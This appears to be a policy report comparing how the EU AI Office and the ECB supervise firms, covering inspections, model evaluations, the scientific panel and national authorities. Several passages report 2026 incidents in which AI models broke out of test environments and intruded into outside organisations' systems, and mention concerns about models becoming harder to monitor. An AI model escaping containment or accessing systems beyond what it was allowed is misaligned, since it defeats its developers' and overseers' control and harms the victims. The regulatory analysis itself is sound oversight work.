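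In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections of significant banks, compared with 165 the year before. There are about 110 significant banks, so this is roughly three inspections for every two banks, although some banks had several and others none. Credit risk was the most frequent subject, with 40 inspections at 35 banks. Inspections of internal governance rose from 24 to 31, and 22 inspections dealt with IT risk. The ECB also launched 77 investigations of internal models, the statistical models that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

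According to the ECB, inspections and model investigations led to almost 63% of the measures it imposed or recommended in 2025 to correct weaknesses. This suggests that inspectors find a lot that the joint teams cannot see from their desks. But the ECB sends inspectors where it already expects trouble, so the same number of visits to banks chosen at random would probably lead to fewer measures.

### Written questions to AI companies

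The AI Office's basic tool is the request for information. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a model provider for the documentation the AI Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own tasks.

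Article 91 is broad enough to cover emails, test results and incident logs. Its weakness is that the company's authorised representatives, or lawyers acting for them, may answer, whereas an ECB inspector can directly question the employee who did the work. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) includes questioning company staff among the Commission's powers. That is right for AI systems, but Article 91 gives officials no express right to interview a model provider's engineers. An engineer who disagreed with the official answer would have to contact the AI Office on their own initiative, for example through its whistleblower tool.

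The Office also obtains information through its technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission planned to continue, and perhaps intensify, after August 2026. There, officials can ask follow-up questions immediately, and engineers can explain details that a lawyer would leave out. But the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading reply to a formal request, so the provider has more reason to check what it writes than what it says in a meeting.

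### Testing a model remotely

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission first adopts a decision specifying the access it needs, the deadline and the technical conditions. It can set a minimum speed and capacity so that a provider cannot grant access too slow for the experts to finish their tests.

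According to the European Commission, its experts can send questions to the model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses. They can also ask for access to the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves). They may also inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. The regulation allows every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it.

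Employee-level access matters because a provider may add filters to the public version of a model. If that version refuses to help with a cyberattack, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the request. Someone who can switch off the filter can test the model with and without it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's experts do. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions, learn which dangers worried the Commission, and prepare its next model for those questions.

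The Commission can choose experts through an open call and keep them on a standing list, hire them through public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must check that they can protect the provider's secrets. This matters because anyone who stole the weights of an advanced model could run it without the company's safeguards. The provider can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise, but the regulation does not give it a veto.

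These powers are in some ways greater than a bank inspector's. A bank's internal models calculate its risks, while an AI model is the product, so an expert with full access can directly observe how it behaves. The closest ECB equivalent, an investigation of an internal model, also covers the controls and governance around the model, such as who may change it and who checks the changes. An evaluation under Article 92 can show that a model can break out of a test environment, but not necessarily that the company ignored a warning.

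Before August 2026, the Commission's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts OpenAI's offer with the pressure on Anthropic to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers applied, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed". The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92 since then.

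The AI safety unit's small size may be one reason for caution. According to Soares, the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's new enforcement tasks, but they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Testing one advanced model thoroughly can take several specialists weeks, and the provider may release the next version before they finish.

### Can the AI Office enter an AI company's offices?

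The AI Office has no power to inspect premises when it supervises general-purpose models. The preamble to the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists three ways for the Office to investigate and act against possible infringements: requesting documents and information, evaluating models, and requesting measures from providers. The Commission's list of its powers over models does not mention premises either. Access to the hosting infrastructure under Regulation 2026/1755 is a technical means of evaluating a model, and is hard to read as permission to enter a data centre.

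The 2026 Omnibus created an inspection power that closely resembles the ECB's for AI systems within the AI Office's competence. These are mainly systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and systems integrated into the largest online platforms. Under Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, and ask staff for explanations. They may also seal rooms and files during the inspection. If somebody obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. National judges can check whether coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive but not whether the inspection is necessary, as with ECB inspections.

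The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers that would be useful after an incident involving one of these systems. It can order a company to keep all the data needed for an investigation, and it can ask a national market surveillance authority to inspect on its behalf. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Article 101, which governs fines on model providers, has no such daily penalty.

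| | ECB: significant banks | AI Office: general-purpose models | AI Office: AI systems within its competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Yes, including regular reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Any employee | No express power | During an inspection |
| Entry to premises | Yes, unannounced if necessary | No | Yes, but only in the EU |
| Technical access | Records, data and internal models | Interfaces, code, weights and hosting infrastructure | The system, with explanations from the company |
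| If the firm obstructs | Help from national authorities, fines | Fines | Help from national authorities, fines and daily penalties |

The Commission has also drafted an implementing regulation for its proceedings on AI systems. It covers matters such as companies' access to the case file and time limits for enforcement, according to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The institute broadly supports these rules but wants better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. The draft sets procedures for powers that the Omnibus has already created. Because it concerns only AI systems, it cannot extend inspections to models.

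The separation between models and systems is less clear in practice than in law. Suppose officials visit OpenAI's Irish office to investigate ChatGPT and find an internal memo about weak risk controls in the underlying model. Under Article 75a(8), they may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. The rules on models are part of the same Act, so the memo could arguably support a case against OpenAI as a model provider.

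The AI Office could not safely use an inspection to look for evidence outside its stated subject, because it must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two antitrust inspections at the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors beforehand about a suspicion that the first inspection decision did not mention. If officials used a complaint about a chatbot as a pretext for searching a model provider's research files, the provider would rely on this judgment.

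Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so they could visit Mistral AI's head office in Paris and talk to the people who build its products, but at an American company they could enter only a European office, which may deal mostly with sales and legal work. They might still find a good deal there, because Article 75a lets them examine data regardless of the medium on which the company stores it, and an employee in Dublin may be able to open files on a server in California. If legislators extended the power to models, inspectors would gain more from the right to examine these files and question staff than from the right to enter a building.

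### The first requests for information

The AI Office's formal requests of 24 August 2026 concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission sent none to some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Providers that received no request may therefore have been under closer observation than those that did.

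The title that Mätzler quotes from the letters, "Simple request for information", could mislead a provider. Under the Omnibus rules on AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must not be misleading. It has to reply only when the request is made by formal decision. Under Article 91, there is no such distinction for models, and the provider "shall supply" the information. A provider that ignored its letter because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

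The Commission then focused on OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in, and on Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, according to Cornelißen, Regnier said that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October.

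The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In speeches that month, Virkkunen said the Office had asked leading developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

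In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the summer's incidents, and a bank supervisor would ask the same kind of question about a weakness that several banks might share.

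On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to evaluate a model or ask further questions without first opening formal proceedings.

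The Commission started with voluntary documents, then asked formal questions, and then asked more specific ones. This is a sensible way to treat a company that cooperates. But in early December, about five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still relying mainly on what the two companies had chosen to write about themselves.

### How the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in

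OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026 and called it an unprecedented security incident, according to Soares. The association DIGITAL SME complained at the end of July that Europe's response "has been silence".

Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Benifei had complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, but JURIST reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about their incidents, and Euractiv links to its earlier story about OpenAI notifying the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI published its post before, or at about the same time as, it notified the officials. Either way, the information came from the company after it had worked out what had happened.

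OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline did not help between May and July, because OpenAI had not yet recognised the incident.

A bank supervisor would probably learn of a comparable failure from the bank too. Suppose a large bank is testing a program that makes payments automatically, and the program escapes from the test system into another bank's network. EU rules on digital risks in finance require the first bank to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The national supervisor passes the report to the ECB. The second bank has the same duty, so the ECB might hear from the victim first. The AI Act, by contrast, did not require Hugging Face, the victim, to tell the AI Office.

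If neither bank had noticed the intrusion, the ECB would have other chances to discover the underlying weakness. An IT inspection might show that nobody reviewed the alarms from the test system. In 2025 the ECB began overseeing threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists attack a bank's live systems as criminals would. These tests can expose a problem similar to the one at OpenAI, because they show whether the bank's staff notice an intruder and how quickly they react.

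Supervisors also get information from employees. Most of the whistleblower reports that bank supervisors could classify by subject in 2025 concerned internal governance, according to Starling Insights. Investigations, including inspections and requests for information, made up 82% of the steps supervisors took to follow up on reports. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, but the office could not send anyone to a company to check a tip about a general-purpose model.

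The supervisors would differ more in what they could do after the report. The ECB could have a team at the bank within days, or without notice if it feared that records might be altered. The inspectors could copy the logs, ask the engineers who first saw the strange traffic what they thought it was and whom they had told, and compare their answers with the managers' account. The Commission can ask OpenAI for the same logs, but it has to know that they exist and describe them in a letter.

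An inspection power would not resolve the main legal doubt about the case, which is whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites believe the incidents therefore fall outside the Act, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the question as the first test of the law's limits. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

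The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. If the exemption covered everything a company did before release, the reference to development would have little effect. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, and that the Act is meant to leave researchers free to test dangerous behaviour in a laboratory. The outcome may depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before the power to fine took effect on 2 August.

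The dispute also matters for future inspections. If the exemption covers all internal testing, a right to enter premises would not let officials investigate the work in which this summer's failures occurred. Legislators who wanted to prevent similar incidents would have to change the Act's scope before expanding the AI Office's powers.

### Whether inspections change what firms do

Economists have studied the effects of bank inspections in Portugal and Italy. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2023), by Diana Bonfim and co-authors, examines "zombie" firms, which are so weak that they survive only because banks keep lending to them. A bank may prefer to renew such a loan because it would have to record a loss if the firm failed. From 2011, during Portugal's international rescue programme, the country's central bank sent inspectors to check the large banks' loans in several rounds. The paper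 uses loan records to compare banks' decisions after an inspection with lending that the inspections had not affected.

They found that after an inspection, a bank was about 20% less likely to refinance a zombie firm. A bank that would have refinanced 50 out of 100 such firms would instead refinance about 40. More of the firms then defaulted. The authorities already had detailed data on individual loans, so this suggests that inspectors can influence a bank in ways that good reporting alone does not. But the inspections took place during a financial crisis, when Portuguese banks were under unusual pressure from many sides, and inspections may have a smaller effect in calmer years.

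Andrea Passalacqua and co-authors studied Italian bank inspections in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2021). Supervisors tend to inspect weak banks, which would probably report more bad loans anyway, so they compared inspected banks with similar ones when the choice of which to inspect was close to random. After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their loans as bad, which implies that they had been reporting them too favourably. Inspected banks also cut lending to weak firms and later lent more to productive ones.

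Both studies give some reason to think that AI developers who report their own risks may present them too favourably, even when the supervisor receives a lot of data, and that an inspector who visits and checks the original records can correct this. The Future Society and other civil society groups made a similar argument in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

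The studies cannot show that inspections would make AI models safer. A bank inspector can check a loan against accounting rules, and researchers can later see whether the borrower repaid it. Experts have no equally accepted way to tell whether a risk assessment for an AI model is wrong, and the worst outcomes may be too rare to study statistically. The banks studied also had a reason to hide losses they probably knew about, whereas OpenAI seems not to have understood its own incident at first.

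There are too few leading AI developers, only about a dozen, to repeat the Italian comparison between inspected and uninspected firms. Even with more than a hundred banks, the ECB has difficulty measuring its own effect because, it says, results may appear late, not show up in the data, or have causes outside its control. In 2025 it therefore developed a method under which supervisory teams should decide, before they start, what they want to change at a bank and how they will recognise the change.

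The AI Office could do something similar by checking individual claims instead of whole companies. A dozen providers' safety reports contain hundreds of specific statements, for example that a team ran a test or fixed a fault. The Office could choose some at random, request the original records under Article 91 and calculate the share of statements the records support. If that share rose over time, the Office would have some evidence that the checks were making the reports more accurate, though not yet that the models were safer.

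## What does the scientific panel do, and what do bank supervisors have in its place?

The scientific panel's 60 outside experts can send the AI Office a formal warning about any general-purpose model, and the Office must then decide within two weeks whether to act. Bank supervisors rely mainly on their own specialists, and no group of outside scientists has a comparable right to issue warnings about an individual bank.

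### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up the panel and choose its members for their scientific or technical knowledge of AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page, the panel issues alerts, helps develop tests for models and advises on which models belong in the stricter class. National market surveillance authorities can also ask the panel for help, but the AI Office decides whether each request is justified.

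*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve for two years and can serve again. If enough suitable people apply, the European Commission must choose one to three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, which leaves up to 12 of the 60 places for everyone else. The Commission has filled 11 of those places with experts from countries such as Canada, the United States, Britain and China.

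National quotas can keep better candidates off a panel. That risk was probably small here, because more than 1,000 people applied (University of Hamburg, 2026) and the Commission may depart from the quotas if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. The quotas also do little to stop one institution from supplying many of the members. According to the University of Cambridge, five current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sit on the panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

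During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update it when something changes. The ban doesn't cover earlier jobs, so someone who left an AI company a week before could join the panel. It also doesn't expressly mention shares, although members would have to declare any that might reasonably look like a conflict. The Commission is stricter with the experts it hires to evaluate models, because it also considers their recent contracts.

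These rules cover ties to companies but not ties to the Commission. The list of members, last updated by the Commission on 5 November 2026, includes Alessandro Abate, the Oxford professor who became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. If Abate still holds both positions, he advises the Office from within and also votes on whether the panel of outside experts should warn it.

### How the panel depends on the AI Office

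The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The panel adopts its own rules of procedure, but the secretariat must propose and agree to them. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays them if the AI Office requested the task. Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation then guarantees only their travel and similar expenses.

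The panel cannot demand documents directly from a provider. A rapporteur who needs them must get the support of at least a third of the members (20 out of 60) and then ask the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read them.

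This restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes alerts harder to agree on. At least 31 members must vote for an alert, and at least 28 of them would have to either rely on public evidence or trust the three colleagues who can see the provider's documents.

### A qualified alert, step by step

Suppose a company releases a model that it trained with slightly less computing than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. University researchers then find that the model breaks into computer networks as well as the most capable models do. The panel could respond with a qualified alert, as follows:

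1. **Grounds.** The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two possible grounds. The panel must have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Both might apply here. The panel doesn't have to prove its suspicion.
2. **Draft.** Some members write the alert. It must give the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The members can add evidence they have gathered themselves, such as their own tests of the public version.
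3. **Vote.** A simple majority of all members must agree, not just a majority of those who vote. An expert who ignores the email therefore has the same effect as one who votes no, unless the panel uses a silence procedure, which its rules may allow.
4. **Delivery.** The panel sends the alert through a secure online system, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
5. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. It must inform the AI Board before it uses any of these powers.
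6. **Follow-up or closure.** If the Office acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures. If it doesn't, it closes the alert.

The Commission can decline to act on an alert, because under Article 90 it "may" use its powers after receiving one. *Recital 163* of the Act's preamble, as published by Mishcon de Reya, goes further and describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a preamble helps courts to interpret a law and cannot by itself turn a choice into a duty. The implementing regulation is also less strict about alerts than about the panel's requests for documents, since it doesn't require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert.

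An alert gives the Commission almost no new power, because it can already question a provider or evaluate a systemic-risk model on its own initiative. The alert's main effect is to make the AI Office make a decision about a particular model by a particular date, knowing that a majority of the panel is worried. An official would want good reasons before closing the case. But the Office could meet the deadline by sending the provider one written question, and the rest of the inquiry has no deadline.

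In the example, the Commission might respond by placing the model in the systemic-risk class. Novelli and colleagues expect providers of models below the computing threshold to contest such decisions, possibly as far as the Court of Justice. They also worry that rich companies could use these disputes to delay the stricter rules. The panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert, but it has good reason to include solid evidence because that would help the Commission defend its decision.

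The Commission has not publicly reported any qualified alert, though the panel may have sent one. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but doesn't specify whether this includes alerts. The Office could arguably receive an alert and close it without the public hearing about it.

### The panel's work since June 2026

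The European Commission took almost a year to assemble the panel. It invited applications in June 2025 in its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and the deadline was 14 September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the members in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement was due to begin.

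The panel's first urgent subject was the summer's break-ins. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen. The members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. One question the companies received in November, about models becoming harder to monitor, closely matches a topic of the October meeting, so the panel may well have suggested it. The panel did this useful work without issuing a formal alert, which would have added little because the Office was already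 investigating.

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time, in Brussels, with some members online. AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions and where they needed scientific advice, and invited the members to propose topics of their own. In the afternoon the experts discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas:

- evaluations of models;
- cyber risk;
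- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and AI systems interact;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still planning most of its work. That is slow compared with how quickly companies release models, though not unusual for 60 people with other jobs. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the panel can move faster when the AI Office asks for help with a specific problem.

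### The nearest equivalents in banking

Three bodies in European financial supervision each do part of the scientific panel's work. They differ in who can start their work and in whether they deal with individual firms.

| | Scientific panel | ECB specialist teams | Administrative Board of Review | ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 outside experts | ECB staff | Five outside experts and two alternates | 15 outside experts and the chair of a technical committee |
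| Term | Two years, renewable | Employed by the ECB | Five years, renewable once | Four years, renewable |
| Who starts the work | The AI Office, national authorities or the panel itself | The ECB | A person or firm affected by an ECB decision | The chair of the ESRB's General Board |
| Subject | Models and risks, including a single provider's model | Individual banks and comparisons between them | One contested decision | The financial system as a whole |
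| Result | Advice, or an alert that the AI Office must assess | Advice within the ECB | A non-binding opinion, after which the ECB takes a new decision | Advice and published reports |

The ECB's own specialists do the work most like the panel's everyday tasks, but full time and with confidential data on more than a hundred banks. A credit specialist can therefore notice that one bank values land far more generously than its competitors do. A panel member who suspects that one developer tests its models less thoroughly than others usually has only public reports to compare.

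But the specialists work within the ECB's hierarchy. If a joint supervisory team rejects a specialist's warning about a bank, the specialist can take it to a manager, but the SSM rules have no equivalent of a qualified alert that would require an answer within two weeks. An employee would also find it harder than a professor to criticise the ECB in public.

Like the scientific panel, the Administrative Board of Review consists of outsiders, but it reviews decisions the ECB has already made. Banks, their directors and others can request a review of a decision that directly affects them, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. The Board often hears both sides in person. It then gives the Supervisory Board an opinion on whether the ECB followed the rules, explained its decision properly and acted proportionately. The Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account when it drafts a new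 decision, but doesn't have to follow it.

According to the ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, an account of the Board's first ten years, the Board finalised 36 opinions between 2014 and August 2024. It found seven requests inadmissible. In the other 29 cases, it recommended that the ECB adopt the same decision again in 17 and make some change in 12, usually by amending the decision or giving better reasons. A review is cheap. According to the ECB, a company pays €5,000 and an individual €500 if the ECB adopts the same decision again.

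A non-binding opinion can still matter in court. In one case the ECB applied a national law that set a flat charge for banks that exceeded the limits on large exposures, meaning loans and other claims on a single borrower or group. The Board of Review concluded that the ECB could not charge the flat amount without explaining why it was proportionate. The EU's General Court took that opinion into account and annulled the ECB's decision.

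AI providers have no equivalent of the Board of Review, so they have to go to court if they want outsiders to review a Commission decision. However, the Board can't start a case itself. It protects firms against a supervisor that goes too far, whereas the scientific panel can also press a supervisor to do more.

The third body is the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for dangers to the EU financial system as a whole. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee* page lists 15 outside members, nearly all of them professors of finance or economics. They meet at least four times a year and have published on topics such as whether Europe has too many banks and how digital technology may change banking. They resemble the panel's members more closely than the other two groups do, but they don't examine individual banks for a supervisor.

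The committee's formal role is to advise when the chair of the ESRB's General Board asks it to, according to the ESRB's *Mandate of the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2011). The General Board makes the decisions. A committee member worried about one bank could write to the ECB, as anyone could, but the ECB would not have to treat the letter as a formal alert.

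Banking may lack an equivalent of the qualified alert because bank supervisors need it less. They have long experience, detailed data and enough specialists of their own. A formal warning about a single bank would also be dangerous if it leaked, because depositors might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have survived. A leaked warning about an AI model could hurt the provider's sales, or show criminals what the model can do, but it wouldn't make the model less safe. Legislators therefore had less reason to keep outside experts away from individual AI companies.

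### What outside experts add

The AI Office's small safety unit can't have a leading expert on every danger, from biological weapons to cyberattacks. The panel lets the Office consult people who have studied a narrow subject for years, without having to hire them. But the panel doesn't add much working time. If every member gave one day a month, together they would do about as much work as three full-time employees. The panel is therefore better suited to criticising a test or suggesting questions than to following a company from day to day.

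The panel could also make political pressure less effective. Unlike AI Office staff, its members must not take instructions from anyone. If the Commission were reluctant to question an American company, an alert from the panel would at least force it to decide. Three members can also request a hearing on a particular theme. The chair may then have the secretariat organise one, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions and say who took part.

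That independence has limits. The Commission appoints the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and decides every two years whether members may stay. Members who want a second term therefore have some reason not to embarrass the Commission. The Board of Review's members are less exposed to this pressure because they serve five-year terms, which the ECB can renew only once. A single four-year term would protect panel members better but make it harder to bring in new expertise quickly.

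Ties to developers are harder to deal with. The people who understand the most advanced models best have often worked for the companies that build them, or with those companies' researchers. If the Commission excluded everyone with such ties, it would lose much of the knowledge it wants. The majority vote gives some protection, because one member with a conflict of interest cannot issue or block an alert alone. It gives less protection against an opinion that many members share because they trained or worked in the same few places.

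The panel's dependence on the AI Office for information is probably its most serious weakness. The panel could warn about a danger visible in a released model, but it would have little chance of discovering one that a company had seen only in its own laboratory. An ECB specialist has access to regular reports and can ask the joint supervisory team for more. The AI Office could reduce this difference by regularly sharing providers' safety reports with a few panel members under strict confidentiality, instead of waiting for 20 members to support a request.

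### Proposals for reforming the advisory bodies

Novelli and colleagues question whether the AI Act needs so many advisory bodies. Besides the AI Board and the scientific panel, the Act created an Advisory Forum, in which companies, civil society groups and academics advise the Commission and the Board. Novelli and colleagues accept that the Board must remain separate because it represents member states, but they see too much overlap between the Forum and the panel. They also note that the panel's advice reaches the Board only indirectly, through the AI Office, which attends Board meetings without a vote.

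They prefer merging the Forum and the panel. A single body could discuss technical and social questions together, and subcommittees would preserve specialised knowledge. If a merger proved impossible, the two bodies could have clearly separate tasks and publish a joint annual report.

A merger would be awkward for qualified alerts. The Forum includes people from industry, and one of its two co-chairs works for a Portuguese AI analytics company. They would help decide whether to warn the AI Office about a provider that might be their own employer's competitor or supplier. Legislators could let only the independent scientists vote on alerts, but those scientists would then form much the same panel as today. This difficulty was less obvious when the paper appeared in 2024, before the Commission had written the rules on alerts or appointed anyone.

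Closer coordination is easier and has already begun. Uuk reports that the panel's chair and vice-chair met the Forum on 16 November 2026 and the AI Board on 18 November to discuss how the three bodies could work together. The panel's leaders can therefore speak to member states directly, which addresses part of the criticism without a new law.

Novelli and colleagues also propose an AI Coordination Hub, where the AI Act's bodies would take decisions together with other EU authorities, such as those for data protection, cybersecurity and medicines. As an example of poor coordination, they mention the Italian data protection authority, which suspended ChatGPT when its counterparts elsewhere in the EU did not. A hub might prevent such differences, but it would add another body to a structure they already consider too complicated, and it wouldn't give the panel better information about AI companies.

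The AI Office could borrow a smaller reform from the ECB's Administrative Board of Review. The Board keeps its opinions confidential, but the ECB publishes how many the Board issues each year and what it recommends. The AI Office could likewise publish how many qualified alerts it receives, how many it closes without action and, in general terms, why. This would keep companies' secrets safe and let Parliament see whether the Commission was ignoring its own experts.

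## How is the work divided with national authorities?

In banking, national supervisors do much of the work, but the ECB can instruct them and take over the supervision of a bank from them. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on them. The Commission cannot instruct the national authorities, and neither side can take over the other's cases.

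### How the ECB directs the supervision of smaller banks

The ECB leaves the 2,000 or so smaller banks to national supervisors, who carry out the regular reviews, send inspectors and set extra capital requirements.

Article 6 of Regulation 1024/2013 lets the ECB influence how national authorities supervise small banks. It can issue general instructions on how national supervisors should treat a category of banks, such as small banks that lend heavily to property developers. It can ask a national supervisor for information or use its own investigative powers at a small bank. National supervisors must also tell it in advance about important draft decisions, such as removing a small bank's directors. The ECB may make non-binding comments on these drafts.

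If instructions and comments are not enough, the ECB can take over supervision of a bank. For example, if BaFin supervised a small Bavarian bank much more leniently than other countries supervise similar banks, the ECB could consult BaFin and then supervise the bank itself, without a new law or the German government's consent. This gives national supervisors a good reason to take the ECB's comments seriously.

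Some supervisory powers exist only in national law. When the ECB needs one of these powers to supervise a significant bank, it can instruct the national supervisor to use it.

### The Landeskreditbank judgment

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank) is a development bank owned by a German state. The ECB classified it as significant because its assets exceeded €30 billion, but L-Bank wanted to stay under German supervision. The SSM rules allow exceptions in "particular circumstances", and L-Bank argued that it qualified because its business carried so little risk that national supervision was sufficient.

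The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 8 May 2019 (case C-450/17 P). It held that the Council had given the ECB exclusive competence for the supervisory tasks in Regulation 1024/2013, and that national supervisors help the ECB carry out some of these tasks for smaller banks. Whether German supervisors could do the job well enough was therefore irrelevant. L-Bank had to show that direct supervision by the ECB was inappropriate in its case, and it had not done so.

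Because the competence belongs to the ECB rather than the member states, a large bank has to justify an exception to ECB supervision, and the ECB does not have to justify taking over each large bank. L-Bank left ECB supervision a few weeks after the judgment anyway, because legislators excluded it and similar German development banks from EU banking law.

The German Federal Constitutional Court took a different view on 30 July 2019. It accepted the SSM on the understanding that national authorities had kept their own competence for smaller banks. The two courts disagree about where the national authorities' power comes from, but this has changed little in practice, since on either view the ECB can issue instructions and take over supervision of a small bank.

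### Models and systems

The SSM divides banks mainly by size, so each bank has one main supervisor at a time. The AI Act divides the work by what is being supervised, so a company that develops both a model and a medical device has a separate supervisor for each. Company size makes no difference, so a start-up and a multinational that sell similar recruitment tools both deal with a national market surveillance authority.

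According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities can examine an AI provider's documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. The Commission does not delegate these powers to them and cannot instruct them on how to handle a case. This is the opposite of the arrangement in the Landeskreditbank judgment.

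The Commission can step in after a national authority has acted. If an authority restricts an AI system that is also on sale in other countries, it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, the other countries have to restrict the system too. The Commission can overrule an authority that is too strict, but it has no similar procedure for an authority that ignores a dangerous system. It could take the member state to court for breaking EU law, but that usually takes years.

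### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model behind it. A developer could have argued that a chatbot made by its subsidiary fell outside this rule. The 2026 Omnibus, in full the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), closed this gap and made the AI Office's competence exclusive. It now covers two groups of systems:

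- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are themselves such a service. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

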